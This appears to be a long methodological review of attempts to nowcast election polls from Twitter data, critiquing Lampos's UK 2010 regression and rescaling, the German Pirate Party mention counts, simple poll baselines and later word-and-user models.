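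| Party | Poll | Raw estimate | Miss | Rescaled estimate | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 38 | 47.6 | +9.6 | 44.2 | +6.2 |
| Labour | 35 | 34.0 | −1.0 | 31.6 | −3.4 |
| Liberal Democrats | 27 | 26.0 | −1.0 | 24.2 | −2.8 |
| Average size of the miss | | | 3.9 | | 4.2 |

Rescaling reduces the largest error but worsens the estimates for the other two parties, which were already nearly right. For that day's estimates, it raises the mean absolute error from 3.9 to 4.2 points but lowers the root mean square error from 5.6 to 4.4.

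Rescaling works well when the estimates for all three parties have the same percentage error. If people tweet more cheerfully than usual on a sunny bank holiday, each estimate might come out 10% too high, at 41.8, 38.5 and 29.7. Rescaling divides them by 1.1, which gives exactly the poll figures. Estimates from a line through zero are especially prone to this kind of error. But if only the tweets about Gordon Brown become more sarcastic, rescaling spreads part of Labour's error to the other parties.

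Rescaled estimates and rescaled polls both add up to 100, so the errors for the three parties cancel out. The largest error is therefore as big as the other two combined, which makes it one and a half times the average. Lampos's lowest average error over all 68 polls was 4.34 points, so unless he left many days unscaled, the worst of the three estimates was off by about 6.5 points on average.

### Estimates below zero

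As an exception, Lampos sets negative estimates to zero and rescales the others only if they add up to more than 100%. Raw estimates of 45, 30 and −5 become 45, 30 and 0, which add up to 75 and so are not rescaled. Raw estimates of 70, 45 and −5 become 70, 45 and 0, which add up to 115 and so are rescaled to 60.9, 39.1 and 0.

Without the exception, the two remaining parties would divide all the support between them. But the exception makes the estimates jump when a party's raw figure crosses zero. If the raw figures are 45, 30 and +0.1, the rule rescales them and gives the first party 59.9%. If the third figure is −0.1 instead, the figures aren't rescaled and the first party gets 45%. A tiny change in the mood of tweets about the Liberal Democrats can thus move the Conservatives by 15 points. Negative estimates were rare, so the jumps probably had little effect on his averages, but they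 could matter a lot to someone following the estimates from day to day.

### What the rescaled figures leave out

Published polls include smaller parties, so Lampos also rescales the three parties' poll figures before comparing them with his estimates. He argues that this changes little, because the three parties together averaged about 90% in the polls, and that anyone can convert the results back to that level. At 90%, a party with 36% in a poll has 40% after rescaling, and an average error of 4.34 points on the rescaled figures is about 3.9 points on the pollster's scale.

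The rescaled figure is even further from a share of all adults. If a fifth of the poll's respondents are undecided, a party with 40% after rescaling has 29% of the whole sample. If some Labour supporters decide not to vote, Labour's poll share falls, but their tweets about it may be as friendly as before. The regression can allow for this only if it happened at the same rate during the calibration period.

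Rescaling also hides any change in the three parties' total. Suppose the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats have 36%, 32% and 22% in one poll, and 32%, 28% and 20% in a later one, after smaller parties have gained 10 points. The rescaled figures are 40%, 35.6% and 24.4% in the first poll and 40%, 35% and 25% in the second. The Conservatives have lost a ninth of their support, but their rescaled figure is still 40%. An estimate that matched the rescaled figures perfectly would miss the smaller parties' gain.

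### The Pirate Party

The choice of parties matters even more when a researcher counts mentions without calibrating them. Tumasjan and colleagues did this for the German election of September 2009, counting only the six parties then in parliament: the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the Free Democrats (FDP), the Left and the Greens. The parties' shares of mentions differed from their shares of the vote by 1.65 percentage points on average, and the parties ranked in the same order by mentions as by votes. The researchers concluded that the number of mentions predicted the result almost as well as the polls.

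The Pirate Party, a three-year-old party outside parliament that campaigned on internet policy, was very active online. According to *Pirate parties transnational mobilization and German elections* (Quack and Dobusch, 2009), about 850,000 people voted for it in its first federal election. That was 2% of the vote, well below the 5% a party normally needs to enter parliament, although the party reached 6% in some constituencies, particularly in cities and university towns.

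Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with their own collection of tweets from the same dates. It contained 178,825 mentions of the six parties, compared with 102,666 in the original, but the shares were similar and the average miss was slightly smaller, at 1.51 points. They then added the Pirates, with these results in per cent:

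| Party | Share of votes for the seven parties | Share of mentions without the Pirates | Share of mentions with the Pirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 28.4 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| CSU | 6.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| SPD | 24.0 | 22.6 | 14.7 |
| FDP | 15.2 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| The Left | 12.4 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Greens | 11.1 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Pirates | 2.1 | not counted | 34.8 |

By this measure the Pirates won the election, and the average error rose to more than 9 points. Half of the total error came from the Pirates' own figure, which was 32.7 points too high. The other half came from dividing by a larger total, which lowered every other party's share. The CDU's estimate fell by 10 points although the number of tweets about the party had not changed. The Pirates received about 25 times as many mentions per vote as the CDU.

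Some of the mentions may not have been about the party. "Piraten" is also the German word for pirates, and Somali hijackers were in the news that year. But even if half of the mentions were irrelevant, the Pirates' share of mentions would have been about 21%, roughly ten times their share of the vote.

Jungherr and colleagues added only the Pirates in this test, although Gayo-Avello's review describes it as covering all the parties that stood. They left the Pirates out when they tried other collection dates, and the average error then never exceeded 3.34 points. Adding one party therefore increased the error far more than changing the dates did.

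Jungherr and colleagues objected mainly that Tumasjan and colleagues had given no reason for counting only those six parties. They also argued that if the Pirates were left out because nobody expected them to enter parliament, that expectation probably came from opinion polls, and a method that needs polls to decide which parties to count is not an independent way of predicting elections.

Their argument is not quite complete, because a researcher could decide before an election, without looking at any poll, to include only the parties in the outgoing parliament. That rule would work as long as the same parties kept winning nearly all the votes, but it would fail when a new party broke through, which is when a fresh source of information would be most valuable.

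Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2011) replied in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* that their data and analyses supported their original conclusions. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, found their arguments unconvincing. He wrote that they had also toned down their claims, saying that tweets were supposed to complement polls rather than replace them and that prediction had not been their main finding. He pointed out that the original title began with "Predicting Elections with Twitter".

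He is a little unfair on the first point, since the 2010 paper had already suggested that Twitter might complement polls. But it had also called tweets a valid real-time indicator of political sentiment, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the Pirates' result.

In *Election Forecasts with Twitter*, a longer version of the Munich group's study, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) argued that Twitter users could predict an election without resembling the electorate. They compared Twitter to a financial market, where traders are not a representative sample either, but prices combine what the traders know. They argued that followers and retweets combine information in a similar way, because people pass on messages they find valuable.

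The Pirate Party is a problem for this theory. A trader who buys too many shares in a weak company loses money, but a party's supporters can retweet each other all day for free. The theory might still work for the information in the tweets, but it gives no reason to expect a party's share of mentions to match its share of votes.

The choice of six parties might simply have been lucky. Gayo-Avello calculated that repeating the previous election's result would have missed by 3.75 points on average in 2009, which is worse than the six-party count did. But he also found that everyone who later tried the method had left out minor parties, so those studies could not show whether other small parties would have caused the same problem.

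Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2016), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, counted mentions of eight parties for the 2013 election, including the Pirates and a new anti-euro party, Alternative für Deutschland. The Pirates won 2.2% of the vote but received 14% of the mentions by keyword and 29% by hashtag. The average error was 7.4 points for keywords and 9.7 for hashtags, compared with 1.1 for the polls. Counting only positive mentions increased the error. Even when people judged the tone of a sample of tweets by hand, the average error was 13.1 points. Jungherr and colleagues concluded that mentions measure attention to a party rather than support for it.

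They also tried counting users instead of tweets. Many people mentioned several parties, so the shares of users who mentioned each party added up to about 265%, and the average miss was 21.1 points. The group found no convincing rule for rescaling the shares. Dividing each share by the total would have cut the average miss to about 7.7 points and produced a plausible-looking election result, but it would have put the FDP first, with 17%, when the party actually won 4.8% and lost all its seats.

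Calibration would probably have prevented the worst of this. If the Pirates had polled 2% throughout a campaign, Lampos's regression would have given them about 2% on a day of average mood, however often their supporters tweeted. If chance moved that estimate by a quarter of its value, the error would be half a point. Lampos could have added the smaller parties without adding much error, if the polls listed them separately. Kalampokis, Tambouris and Tarabanis, who also used Twitter to study the 2010 election, covered only the three main parties too.

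### From nine voters in ten to about half

Lampos's assumption was reasonable for 2010. The Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats won 88% of the vote across the United Kingdom, and about two points more in Great Britain, the area most polls cover. At the 2024 general election their combined share was 70%. Reform UK, which did not exist in 2010, won 14%, and the Greens nearly 7%.

The share then fell much further in the polls. The three parties together had 51% in Opinium's December *Voting Intention* (2025), 44% in Find Out Now's *Voting Intention 24th December 2025* (2025), and 52% in YouGov's *Survey Results* (2026) for 25–26 January 2026. Reform UK led in all three polls. NatCen's *Who supports Reform* links the party's rise partly to a loss of trust in how Britain is governed, and perhaps in the abilities of both traditional parties of government.

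The next table applies Lampos's rule to the highest and the lowest of these totals. The figures are percentages:

| Party | YouGov | Rescaled | Find Out Now | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 17 | 32.7 | 18 | 40.9 |
| Labour | 21 | 40.4 | 14 | 31.8 |
| Liberal Democrats | 14 | 26.9 | 12 | 27.3 |
| Three parties together | 52 | 100 | 44 | 100 |
| Reform UK | 25 | left out | 30 | left out |
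| Greens | 16 | left out | 17 | left out |

The rescaled figures are about twice the real ones. A reader who saw Labour on 40% would expect it to win an election easily, but YouGov had it four points behind Reform UK. Converting back with the old 90% would still give Labour 36%, 15 points too high. Rescaling also exaggerates differences between pollsters. The two firms differed by one point on the Conservatives before rescaling and by eight points after it, because they reported different support for the parties left out.

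The three-party share may have recovered since. In the More in Common poll of November 2026, Labour and the Conservatives together had 57.5% of the unweighted answers that named a party. If the Liberal Democrats were still on 12 to 14%, the three parties would have had about 70%. That is a rough guess, but if it is right, the share changed greatly for the second time within a year, and a fixed conversion factor cannot account for such changes.

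An easy fix would be to multiply the rescaled estimates by the three parties' combined share in the latest poll. With YouGov's combined share of 52%, Labour's rescaled 40.4% becomes 21% again. This works only while the combined share stays the same. If voters leave for Reform UK the next day, the estimates won't reflect this until the next poll.

A better fix is to estimate every party with substantial support separately and group the rest together. Each needs its own keywords, and "Reform" is ambiguous because people also tweet about pension reform and prison reform. Each also needs enough recent polls to fit a weight. A new party has none, so even this method would detect a sudden breakthrough late.

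Researchers could avoid rescaling by predicting each party's share from the sentiment scores of all the parties, plus an intercept, instead of from its own score alone. Each least-squares estimate is a weighted sum of that party's past poll figures. Because every party has the same predictors, the weights are the same for all of them, and the intercept makes the weights add up to 1. The poll figures for each date add up to 100, so the estimates do too.

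An estimate can still be negative. With six parties or groups, each regression also has up to seven numbers to fit, compared with one in Lampos's model. Because the 68 polls are not independent, overfitting is a real danger. A researcher would have to test whether the extra scores improve the estimates on polls left out of the fitting.

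## Accuracy in the UK 2010 study and against simple baselines

The best result in the UK 2010 study was an average error of 4.34 points against YouGov's figures over 68 polls. Guessing the average of the other polls each time, without using Twitter, would have given an average error of about 3.3 points, and repeating the previous poll would have given about 1.4. The study includes no comparison with simple baselines like these.

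### Leaving out one poll at a time

In his main test, Lampos set one poll aside, fitted the three weights to the other 67 and estimated the excluded poll from tweets posted on the days it covered. He did this for each of the 68 polls and averaged the errors. The table shows the results for mean scores before he removed any unclear tweets. Errors are in points, with the three parties' shares rescaled to add up to 100.

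| Word weights | Conservatives | Labour | Liberal Democrats | All three | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over parts of speech | 12.24 | 10.66 | 10.10 | 11.00 | 0.46 |
| With the tagger | 36.06 | 17.86 | 15.12 | 23.02 | 0.94 |
| With the tagger and synonyms | 4.22 | 3.75 | 5.10 | 4.36 | 0.21 |

Removing the unclear tweets lowered the last average to 4.34, the best result in the test. The best result with class counts was 4.97, also with synonyms.

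The ranking error measures whether the estimates put the parties in the right order. For each poll, Lampos counted how many places each party was from its true position, added the three numbers and divided by 4, the largest possible total. The published figure is the average over all polls. If the estimates swap the Conservatives and Labour, each of those parties is one place out, so the poll scores 2/4 = 0.5. If they reverse the order of all three, the first and last are each two places out and the poll scores 1.

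Guessing the order at random gives an average error of 0.67, because one of the six possible orders scores 0, two score 0.5 and three score 1. The plain lexicon's 0.46 is better than guessing, and the tagger's 0.94 is much worse. The best setting scored 0.19, equivalent to swapping two neighbouring parties in 26 of the 68 polls and ranking the rest correctly.

A leave-one-out test works well when observations are independent. YouGov's polls resembled their neighbours and often overlapped with them, so when Lampos left out a poll, near copies of it stayed in the fitting data.

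With a flexible model, this could make the results look far too good, because the model could memorise the neighbours. The effect is smaller here, since each party has only one weight and removing one of the 68 polls barely changes it. For the same reason, the test error is almost the same as the error on the fitting data, so it measures how well a single weight describes the whole campaign in hindsight. The weight used for a January poll already depends on polls from May, so it could not have been known in January.

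### The test on 26 polls

Lampos ran a second test, partly because the first data set was small. He numbered the polls by date, fitted the weights to polls 1–30 and 47–58, and tested them on the other 26. The most accurate version again used synonyms, this time with class counts and without the unclear tweets. Its average error was 3.49 points: 4.49 for the Conservatives, 2.46 for Labour and 3.51 for the Liberal Democrats. Its ranking error was 0.0962, equivalent to swapping two neighbouring parties in five of the 26 polls. The versions without synonyms were still off by 8 to 23 points.

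This test is stricter than the first, but only the last ten test polls, from 25 April to 5 May, came after all the polls used for fitting. Sixteen earlier test polls, from 24 March to 13 April, fall between the two fitting blocks, so the model was fitted to polls from both before and after them.

The Liberal Democrats' surge after the debate of 15 April falls inside the second fitting block, so neither test block contains a turning point. In the last ten polls the Conservatives stayed between 33% and 35%, Labour between 27% and 30%, and the Liberal Democrats between 28% and 31%, except in one poll that put them at 24%. The test blocks therefore tested whether the model could distinguish the quiet period before the surge from the one after it, but not whether it could detect a change as it happened.

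A more realistic test would be to fit the weights to all polls up to a given day, estimate the next few, add those polls to the fitting data and repeat. Lampos and colleagues did this a year later.

### What the permutation test shows

For the second test, Lampos also reported p-values. He shuffled the sentiment scores at random, so that a score from April might end up beside a poll from February, then fitted the weights again and measured the error. He did this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled models that had a smaller error than the real one, and he counted anything below 0.05 as statistically significant.

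With synonyms and mean scores, 19 of the 1,000 shuffled models beat the real one. That fell to 6 after he removed the unclear tweets. With synonyms and class counts, no shuffled model beat the real one. The published p-value of 0 for that setting means probably below 0.001, since 1,000 shuffles are too few to measure a smaller value. Without synonyms, the results were no better than chance. For the tagger with mean scores, more than half of the shuffled models did better than the real one.

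The test checks only whether it matters which score goes with which poll. A model can pass it and still be worse than a guess that uses no tweets, because the shuffled models are poor estimators. Suppose a party has 40% in every poll while its score alternates between 0.01 and 0.03. The fitted weight is 1,600, so every estimate is either 16% or 48%, with or without shuffling. Guessing 40% every time would give no error.

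Shuffling also assumes that the days are interchangeable, which they are not when both series drift. After 15 April, almost everything about political Twitter changed at once, as did the polls. Any measurement that shifted to a new level after the debate would beat most shuffled versions of itself, even if it had nothing to do with how people intended to vote. Something similar happened in the 2008 American data, where O'Connor and colleagues found that the number of tweets mentioning McCain, averaged over 15 days, had a correlation of 0.74 with support for Obama. They suspected that both followed the amount of election news, most of which was good for Obama.

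A fairer test would keep the scores in order and shift the whole series along the polls, moving scores from the end to the beginning. The shifted series would drift as much as the real one but would no longer line up with the poll dates. With 68 polls there are only 67 such shifts, so the p-value could not fall below about 0.015, which would be much weaker evidence than "0 out of 1,000".

### The missing baselines

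Gayo-Avello lists the lack of reasonable baselines among the main weaknesses of early work on predicting elections from Twitter. He proposes the previous election's result as a baseline for predicting a vote. For estimating current polls, the natural baselines are the average of the polls used to fit the model and the most recent poll.

Both are easy to work out for 2010 because YouGov's figures are public. The firm published 69 polls between 5 January and 5 May, one more than Lampos used. The dates he gives for his fitting blocks show that the extra poll is one of the first 31, when the figures hardly moved, so it makes no real difference. The next table gives the mean absolute errors after rescaling each poll to the three parties, as he did:

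| | Conservatives | Labour | Liberal Democrats | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All polls** | | | | |
| Best tweet model (leave-one-out) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Average of all the other polls | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Previous poll | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| **The 26 test polls** | | | | |
| Best tweet model | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average of the fitting polls | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
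| Last fitting poll before each test block | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Previous poll | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The average of the polls is the fairest baseline because it uses exactly the polls that the tweet model was fitted to. It is more accurate than the tweet model in both tests. So is the last fitting poll before each test block, even though using it meant repeating a poll from 24 March, which had Labour unusually high, for nearly three weeks.

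The previous-poll baseline has an advantage over the tweet model because it uses fresh polls during the test period. The advantage is realistic, since anyone making a nowcast in April 2010 could have read the previous day's YouGov poll in the newspaper. The baseline's error of 1.2 to 1.4 points is also close to the best possible. A poll of 1,500 people misses the truth by about one point per party through chance alone, so even perfect knowledge of public opinion would have produced an error of roughly that size against these polls.

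Ranking error leads to a similar conclusion in the main test. Always ranking the Conservatives first, Labour second and the Liberal Democrats third would have given an error between 0.10 and 0.13 over all the polls, depending on how one counts the four ties between Labour and the Liberal Democrats. The best tweet model in the leave-one-out test had an error of 0.19. On the 26 test polls, the fixed order has an error between 0.096 and 0.15, so at best it equals the model's 0.0962.

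These figures are also evidence against leaving out the intercept. A line with a large intercept and an almost flat slope, which Lampos rejected as overfitting, would have predicted roughly each party's average poll, and the error of that average was a point lower than his best model's.

On the 26 test polls, the model missed the Liberal Democrats' share by 3.5 points, whereas no fixed guess could have missed by less than 4.1, because the party was at about 21% on the rescaled scale in the first block and about 31% in the second. The tweet scores must therefore have contained some information about the difference between the two periods. This evidence is modest, because it rests on a single change in one party's support, and the improvement came with much larger errors for the Conservatives.

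### Why synonyms helped

Lampos suggests that the synonyms probably amplified a political signal in the tweets. The baseline results fit a more mundane explanation, that the synonyms may mostly have made the scores steadier. This would have pulled the estimates towards each party's average poll, which does well as a prediction here. This explanation is an inference, since he did not publish the scores themselves.

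The procedure should produce steadier scores. Common words such as "good", "people" and "work" appear every day, and each always brings in the same synonyms. This adds a similar amount to each day's score, so the part that varies from day to day becomes small by comparison.

The errors fit this too. In the leave-one-out test, the version with synonyms was least accurate for the Liberal Democrats and most accurate for Labour, as the average poll was. Its errors also varied less from poll to poll, with a typical spread of 2.1 points, down from 8.3 with the plain lexicon.

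But steadiness cannot be the whole explanation. Shuffling perfectly steady scores would have changed nothing, yet the real model consistently beat its shuffled versions. Most likely, the synonyms made the scores steady enough to reveal a small but real shift in April. Lampos could have separated the two effects by measuring the error of the same model with every score replaced by its party's average. If that error had also been near 4 points, the synonyms would have contributed little beyond stability.

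### The polls and the result

All these errors measure the distance to YouGov's polls, and the polls themselves were some way from the result. The British Polling Council (2010) compared the final polls of nine firms with the vote in Great Britain two days after the election:

| | Conservatives | Labour | Liberal Democrats | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov's final poll | 35 | 28 | 28 | 9 |
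| Result | 37 | 30 | 24 | 10 |

All nine firms put the Liberal Democrats too high and Labour too low. Their average errors ranged from 1.25 points for ICM to 3.25 for Angus Reid and TNS BMRB, with YouGov at 2.25. Chance cannot explain YouGov's error on the Liberal Democrats, because the firm interviewed almost 6,500 people for that poll, which would normally put the figure within about one point.

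Pickup, Matthews and colleagues (2011), in *Why did the polls overestimate Liberal Democrat support?*, modelled all the campaign's polls together to separate each firm's habits from real changes in opinion and from sampling error. They found robust evidence that the polls had overestimated the Liberal Democrats, but no evidence that voters had swung away from the party at the last moment or that any particular polling method was to blame.

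According to *2015 opinion poll error same as the one that caused Lib Dems*, researchers at the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, later attributed the polling error to pollsters interviewing too many likely voters from groups that seldom vote, such as students. People in those groups leaned towards the Liberal Democrats in 2010 and Labour in 2015. The resulting error in 2010 was about 4 points.

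A tweet model fitted to these polls reproduces their error. Rescaled to three parties, YouGov's final poll missed the result by 2.9 points on average, so an estimate that matched it perfectly would have missed by the same amount. The average of all YouGov's polls since January, the crude baseline in the table above, missed by only 1.6 points. This was luck, because the early polls were too low for the Liberal Democrats' eventual vote and the late ones too high, so their errors partly cancelled. An estimate can therefore be close to the polls without being close to the vote, and Lampos compared his estimates only with the polls.

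### The word-and-user model of 2013

Lampos and colleagues did compare their model, which learns from polls which words and users matter, with baselines.

The data for one day form a table $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each word. Each entry is the share of that user's tweets on that day that contained the word. The estimate for a party is

$$f(X) = u^{\mathsf T} X w + \beta,$$

where $u$ holds a weight for each user, $w$ a weight for each word, and $\beta$ is the intercept. Suppose the weights for a party in government are −20 for "cuts" and +10 for "growth", and the intercept is 38. A journalist with a weight of 1 uses "cuts" in 10% of tweets and "growth" in 5%, which contributes −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. A student with a weight of 0.5 uses "cuts" in 20% of tweets and never "growth", which contributes half of −4. A football fan with a weight of 0 contributes nothing. The estimate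 is 38 − 1.5 − 2 = 34.5%.

All users share the same word weights, which keeps the model manageable. The British data covered about 42,000 users and 80,976 words. A separate weight for every combination would have meant 3.4 billion weights, while the shared version needs about 123,000. That is still hundreds of times more than the 240 YouGov polls, from April 2010 to February 2012, available for training, so ordinary least squares would fit those polls perfectly but fail to predict new ones.

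The group therefore added a penalty for large weights to the sum of squared errors. The penalty, known as the elastic net, is

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + \alpha\sum_j |w_j|\right),$$

with a similar term for the users. The part with absolute values pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the model drops most words and users. The part with squares keeps the result stable when several words tend to appear together. $\lambda$ sets how strict the penalty is and $\alpha$ the mix of the two parts, and the researchers chose both on polls that they had held back for the purpose.

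Finding the best user weights $u$ and word weights $w$ together is hard, but finding one is easy when the other is fixed. The program therefore alternated between them, solving for the word weights with the user weights fixed, then for the user weights with the word weights fixed. Errors on the held-back polls began to rise again after 11 steps because the model had started to overfit. The researchers stopped the procedure after four steps.

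This first model treated each party separately. A second model fitted all the parties together. It kept or dropped each word and user for all parties at once, but gave those it kept a different weight for each party, so a word could count for Labour and against the Conservatives. This suits politics, where support for one party often means opposition to another.

For the test, the researchers fitted each model to a run of past polls and estimated the next five. They then added those five to the fitting data and estimated the following five, ten times in all. That made 50 test polls, all later than the polls used to estimate them. The baselines were the average of the past polls, the last past poll, and an ordinary linear model of word frequencies that ignored who wrote the words. The errors are root mean square errors, averaged over the ten steps:

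| United Kingdom | Conservatives | Labour | Liberal Democrats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past poll | 2.27 | 1.66 | 1.14 | 1.69 |
| Last poll | 2.00 | 2.07 | 1.10 | 1.72 |
| Words only | 3.85 | 2.91 | 2.45 | 3.07 |
| Words and users, each party separately | 1.94 | 1.64 | 1.14 | 1.57 |
| Words and users, all parties together | 1.79 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 1.48 |

The joint model was the most accurate for every party, a better result than the UK 2010 study's. It beat the best baseline by about 0.2 points for the Conservatives and by less than 0.1 for each of the other parties, and the paper gives no margin of error for these differences. For the Liberal Democrats, the separate model had the same error as the average past poll. The separate model's estimates were nearly flat for all the parties, and it missed every change in the race between the Conservatives and Labour except at one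 test point. The joint model followed that race much better.

A single last poll is also a weaker baseline than it appears, because its own chance error adds to that of the poll it is meant to predict. If opinion did not move and each poll had a typical chance error of 1.2 points, repeating the last poll would give a root mean square error of $1.2\sqrt{2}$, or 1.70. Averaging the last five polls would give $1.2\sqrt{1+1/5}$, or 1.31. The real error of the last-poll baseline was 1.72, so most of it could be chance error in the polls. The group did not try an average of the latest few polls, which might well have matched the joint model.

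The Austrian results, from tweets and polls of 2012, were less clear:

| Austria | Social Democrats | People's Party | Freedom Party | Greens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past poll | 1.54 | 1.37 | 3.30 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| Last poll | 1.15 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Words only | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.04 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| Words and users, each party separately | 1.39 | 1.31 | 2.89 | 1.21 | 1.70 |
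| Words and users, all parties together | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.76 | 1.37 | 1.44 |

The joint model beat the last poll by 0.03 points on average and the words-only model by 0.003. The last poll was the most accurate for two of the four parties. Lampos and colleagues suggest that learning which users to ignore helped less here because Austrian experts had already picked the accounts.

No firm polled Austrian voters often enough, so the group combined polls from several firms. This gave them 65 polls, which they expanded to 98 by copying a poll to the day before it wherever possible. When a copy fell at the end of the fitting data and its original at the start of the test data, the fitting data already contained the correct answer for the first test day, and the last-poll baseline was exactly right for that day. The 50 test polls also include copies, so they contain fewer than 50 separate measurements.

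The group looked at the highest- and lowest-scoring tweets, and some of the scores make political sense. A journalist's tweet about a Labour complaint that the Liberal Democrats had broken electoral rules counted against the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats' coalition partners. It is harder to explain why an art magazine's announcement of a website about radical Liverpool counted strongly for Labour, or why a Labour politician's delight at a former party worker's new job counted against the party. The model fits whatever rose and fell with the polls, and with 123,000 weights and at most 240 polls, some of that will be coincidence.

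The researchers note in a footnote that they could easily have given the model the last poll as an extra input, and that this would probably have made it more accurate. Testing that version would have shown whether tweets add any information beyond the polls, which is a more useful question.

### Adding tweets to past polls

O’Connor and colleagues had run such a test in 2010, on Gallup's index of economic confidence. For each day in 2008 and 2009 they fitted a line to the data available by then and forecast the index 30 days ahead. The forecast used the sentiment of "jobs" tweets over 15 days, so the newest tweets were 30 days old on the target date and the oldest 44. They then compared the forecasts with what Gallup reported:

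| Forecast based on | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Tweets alone | 77.5% |
| The index 30 days earlier | 80.4% |
| Both | 81.0% |

Based on the squared correlations, Gallup's past results explained 64.6% of the variation, and adding the tweets raised this to 65.6%. The researchers call the improvement very small.

Even the 77.5% overstates how much the tweets contributed. The "tweets alone" forecast also used recent values of the index, through its refitted intercept. In 2008 and early 2009, the coefficient on the tweets was close to zero or negative, so the forecast came almost entirely from the intercept. Tweet sentiment missed a temporary rise in confidence in August and September 2008. Tweets helped from the middle of 2009, when sentiment rose as confidence recovered, but one recovery is little evidence that they would help predict the next one.

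The comparison might turn out differently where polls are old or missing, because then there is no good recent figure to repeat. *Predicting and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter Textual Data* reports an out-of-sample test on polls in American states, in which measures built from the text of tweets tracked the polls and "to some degree" predicted them. These measures can also produce estimates for unpolled states and for periods shorter than a day.

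## Tests on other elections

O'Connor and colleagues also compared tweets about Barack Obama with two kinds of political poll. In 2009, the ratio of positive to negative tweets containing "obama", averaged over 15 days, had a correlation of 0.725 with his job approval in Gallup's daily poll. During the 2008 campaign, the ratio's correlation with his support in election polls was −0.08.

Much of the 2009 correlation comes from a shared downward trend. Obama's approval fell from the start of his presidency, and the sentiment ratio generally fell too. Almost anything else that fell through 2009 would also have correlated well with his approval.

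Election polls are also harder to match than approval ratings. Approval polls measure opinion of one person, as sentiment scores do, while election polls measure a choice between candidates. Many of the 2008 polls also let people answer that they were undecided, preferred a third party or did not plan to vote. Someone who complains about Obama every day may still prefer him to John McCain. The sentiment scores for Obama and McCain had a slight positive correlation, but they should have moved in opposite directions if they reflected voters' choice between the two.

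The correlation is higher with a narrower selection of polls. In an informal study, Lindsay scored Facebook posts and found a correlation of 0.57 with polls by a single pollster, Rasmussen, over 100 days in the summer and autumn of 2008. O'Connor's group found a correlation of 0.44 between tweets and the same polls, but only with a different lag. After similar tuning, some of the unrelated words tested by Ferg and colleagues correlated more strongly than that.

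### Attention and support

Counting tweets worked better than sentiment in 2008, at least for Obama. The number of tweets containing "obama" had a correlation of 0.52 with his support from day to day, and 0.79 when averaged over 15 days. But the number containing "mccain" also rose with Obama's support, with a correlation of 0.74. If mentions indicated support, tweets about McCain should have become more common when McCain was doing well.

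Mentions measure attention, which both good and bad news about a candidate attract. Suppose two candidates each get 1,000 mentions a day, and one of them gets 3,000 the day after insulting a television audience. His share of mentions rises from 50% to 75%, while his support probably falls. In the 2011 Irish election, Bermingham and Smeaton found that the Green Party got a relatively large number of tweets because people were commenting on how little support it had. *140 Characters to Victory?* (Burnap, Gibson and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of the 2013 Italian election in which the researchers overestimated the two main parties. They blamed their search terms, which included the names of two former prime ministers, Mario Monti and Silvio Berlusconi, who was on trial at the time.

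Large parties usually get more tweets than small ones because they have more members, candidates and press coverage. Mention counts can therefore rank parties roughly by size, but so can the previous election's result. Estimating voting intention requires knowing how support has changed since that election, and mention counts are a poor measure of that change.

### Six Senate races in 2010

Metaxas and colleagues tried tweet counts and a word list on six close US Senate races in 2010. The Massachusetts special election was on 19 January and the other five were on 2 November. The researchers had 234,697 tweets for Massachusetts and 13,019 for the other five races combined, and dropped tweets that named both candidates.

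The first method gave each candidate their share of the mentions before election day. The second used the OpinionFinder list and treated a negative tweet about one candidate as support for the other:

$$\text{share}(A) = \frac{\text{pos}_A + \text{neg}_B}{\text{pos}_A + \text{neg}_A + \text{pos}_B + \text{neg}_B}$$

If candidate A has 300 positive and 200 negative tweets, and candidate B has 200 positive and 300 negative, A's estimated share is (300 + 300)/1,000, or 60%. The next table gives the Democrat's percentage of the two-candidate vote and both estimates of it, with the size of each error in brackets.

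| State | Democrat and Republican | Result | Tweet counts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Coakley, Brown | 47.6 | 53.9 (6.3) | 46.5 (1.1) |
| Colorado | Bennet, Buck | 50.9 | 26.3 (24.6) | 63.3 (12.4) |
| Nevada | Reid, Angle | 53.1 | 51.2 (1.9) | 48.4 (4.7) |
| California | Boxer, Fiorina | 54.1 | 57.9 (3.8) | 47.8 (6.3) |
| Kentucky | Conway, Paul | 44.3 | 4.7 (39.6) | 43.1 (1.2) |
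| Delaware | Coons, O'Donnell | 58.6 | 32.1 (26.5) | 38.8 (19.8) |
| Average miss | | | 17.1 | 7.6 |

Tweet counts correctly predicted the winner in Nevada, California and Kentucky, and sentiment did so in Massachusetts, Colorado and Kentucky. Each method was right in three of six races, which is what coin flips would achieve on average. Predicting the winner is also a weak test. In Kentucky, tweet counts correctly predicted that Rand Paul would win, but they gave him 95% of the vote and he received 56%.

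Gayo-Avello calculated that repeating the previous election's result in these states would have missed by 8.85 points on average, slightly more than sentiment did. The races were known to be close, and simply guessing 50% in all six would have missed by 4.1 points. *Limits of Electoral Predictions using Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj, 2011) reports that professional polls typically miss by 2 or 3 points.

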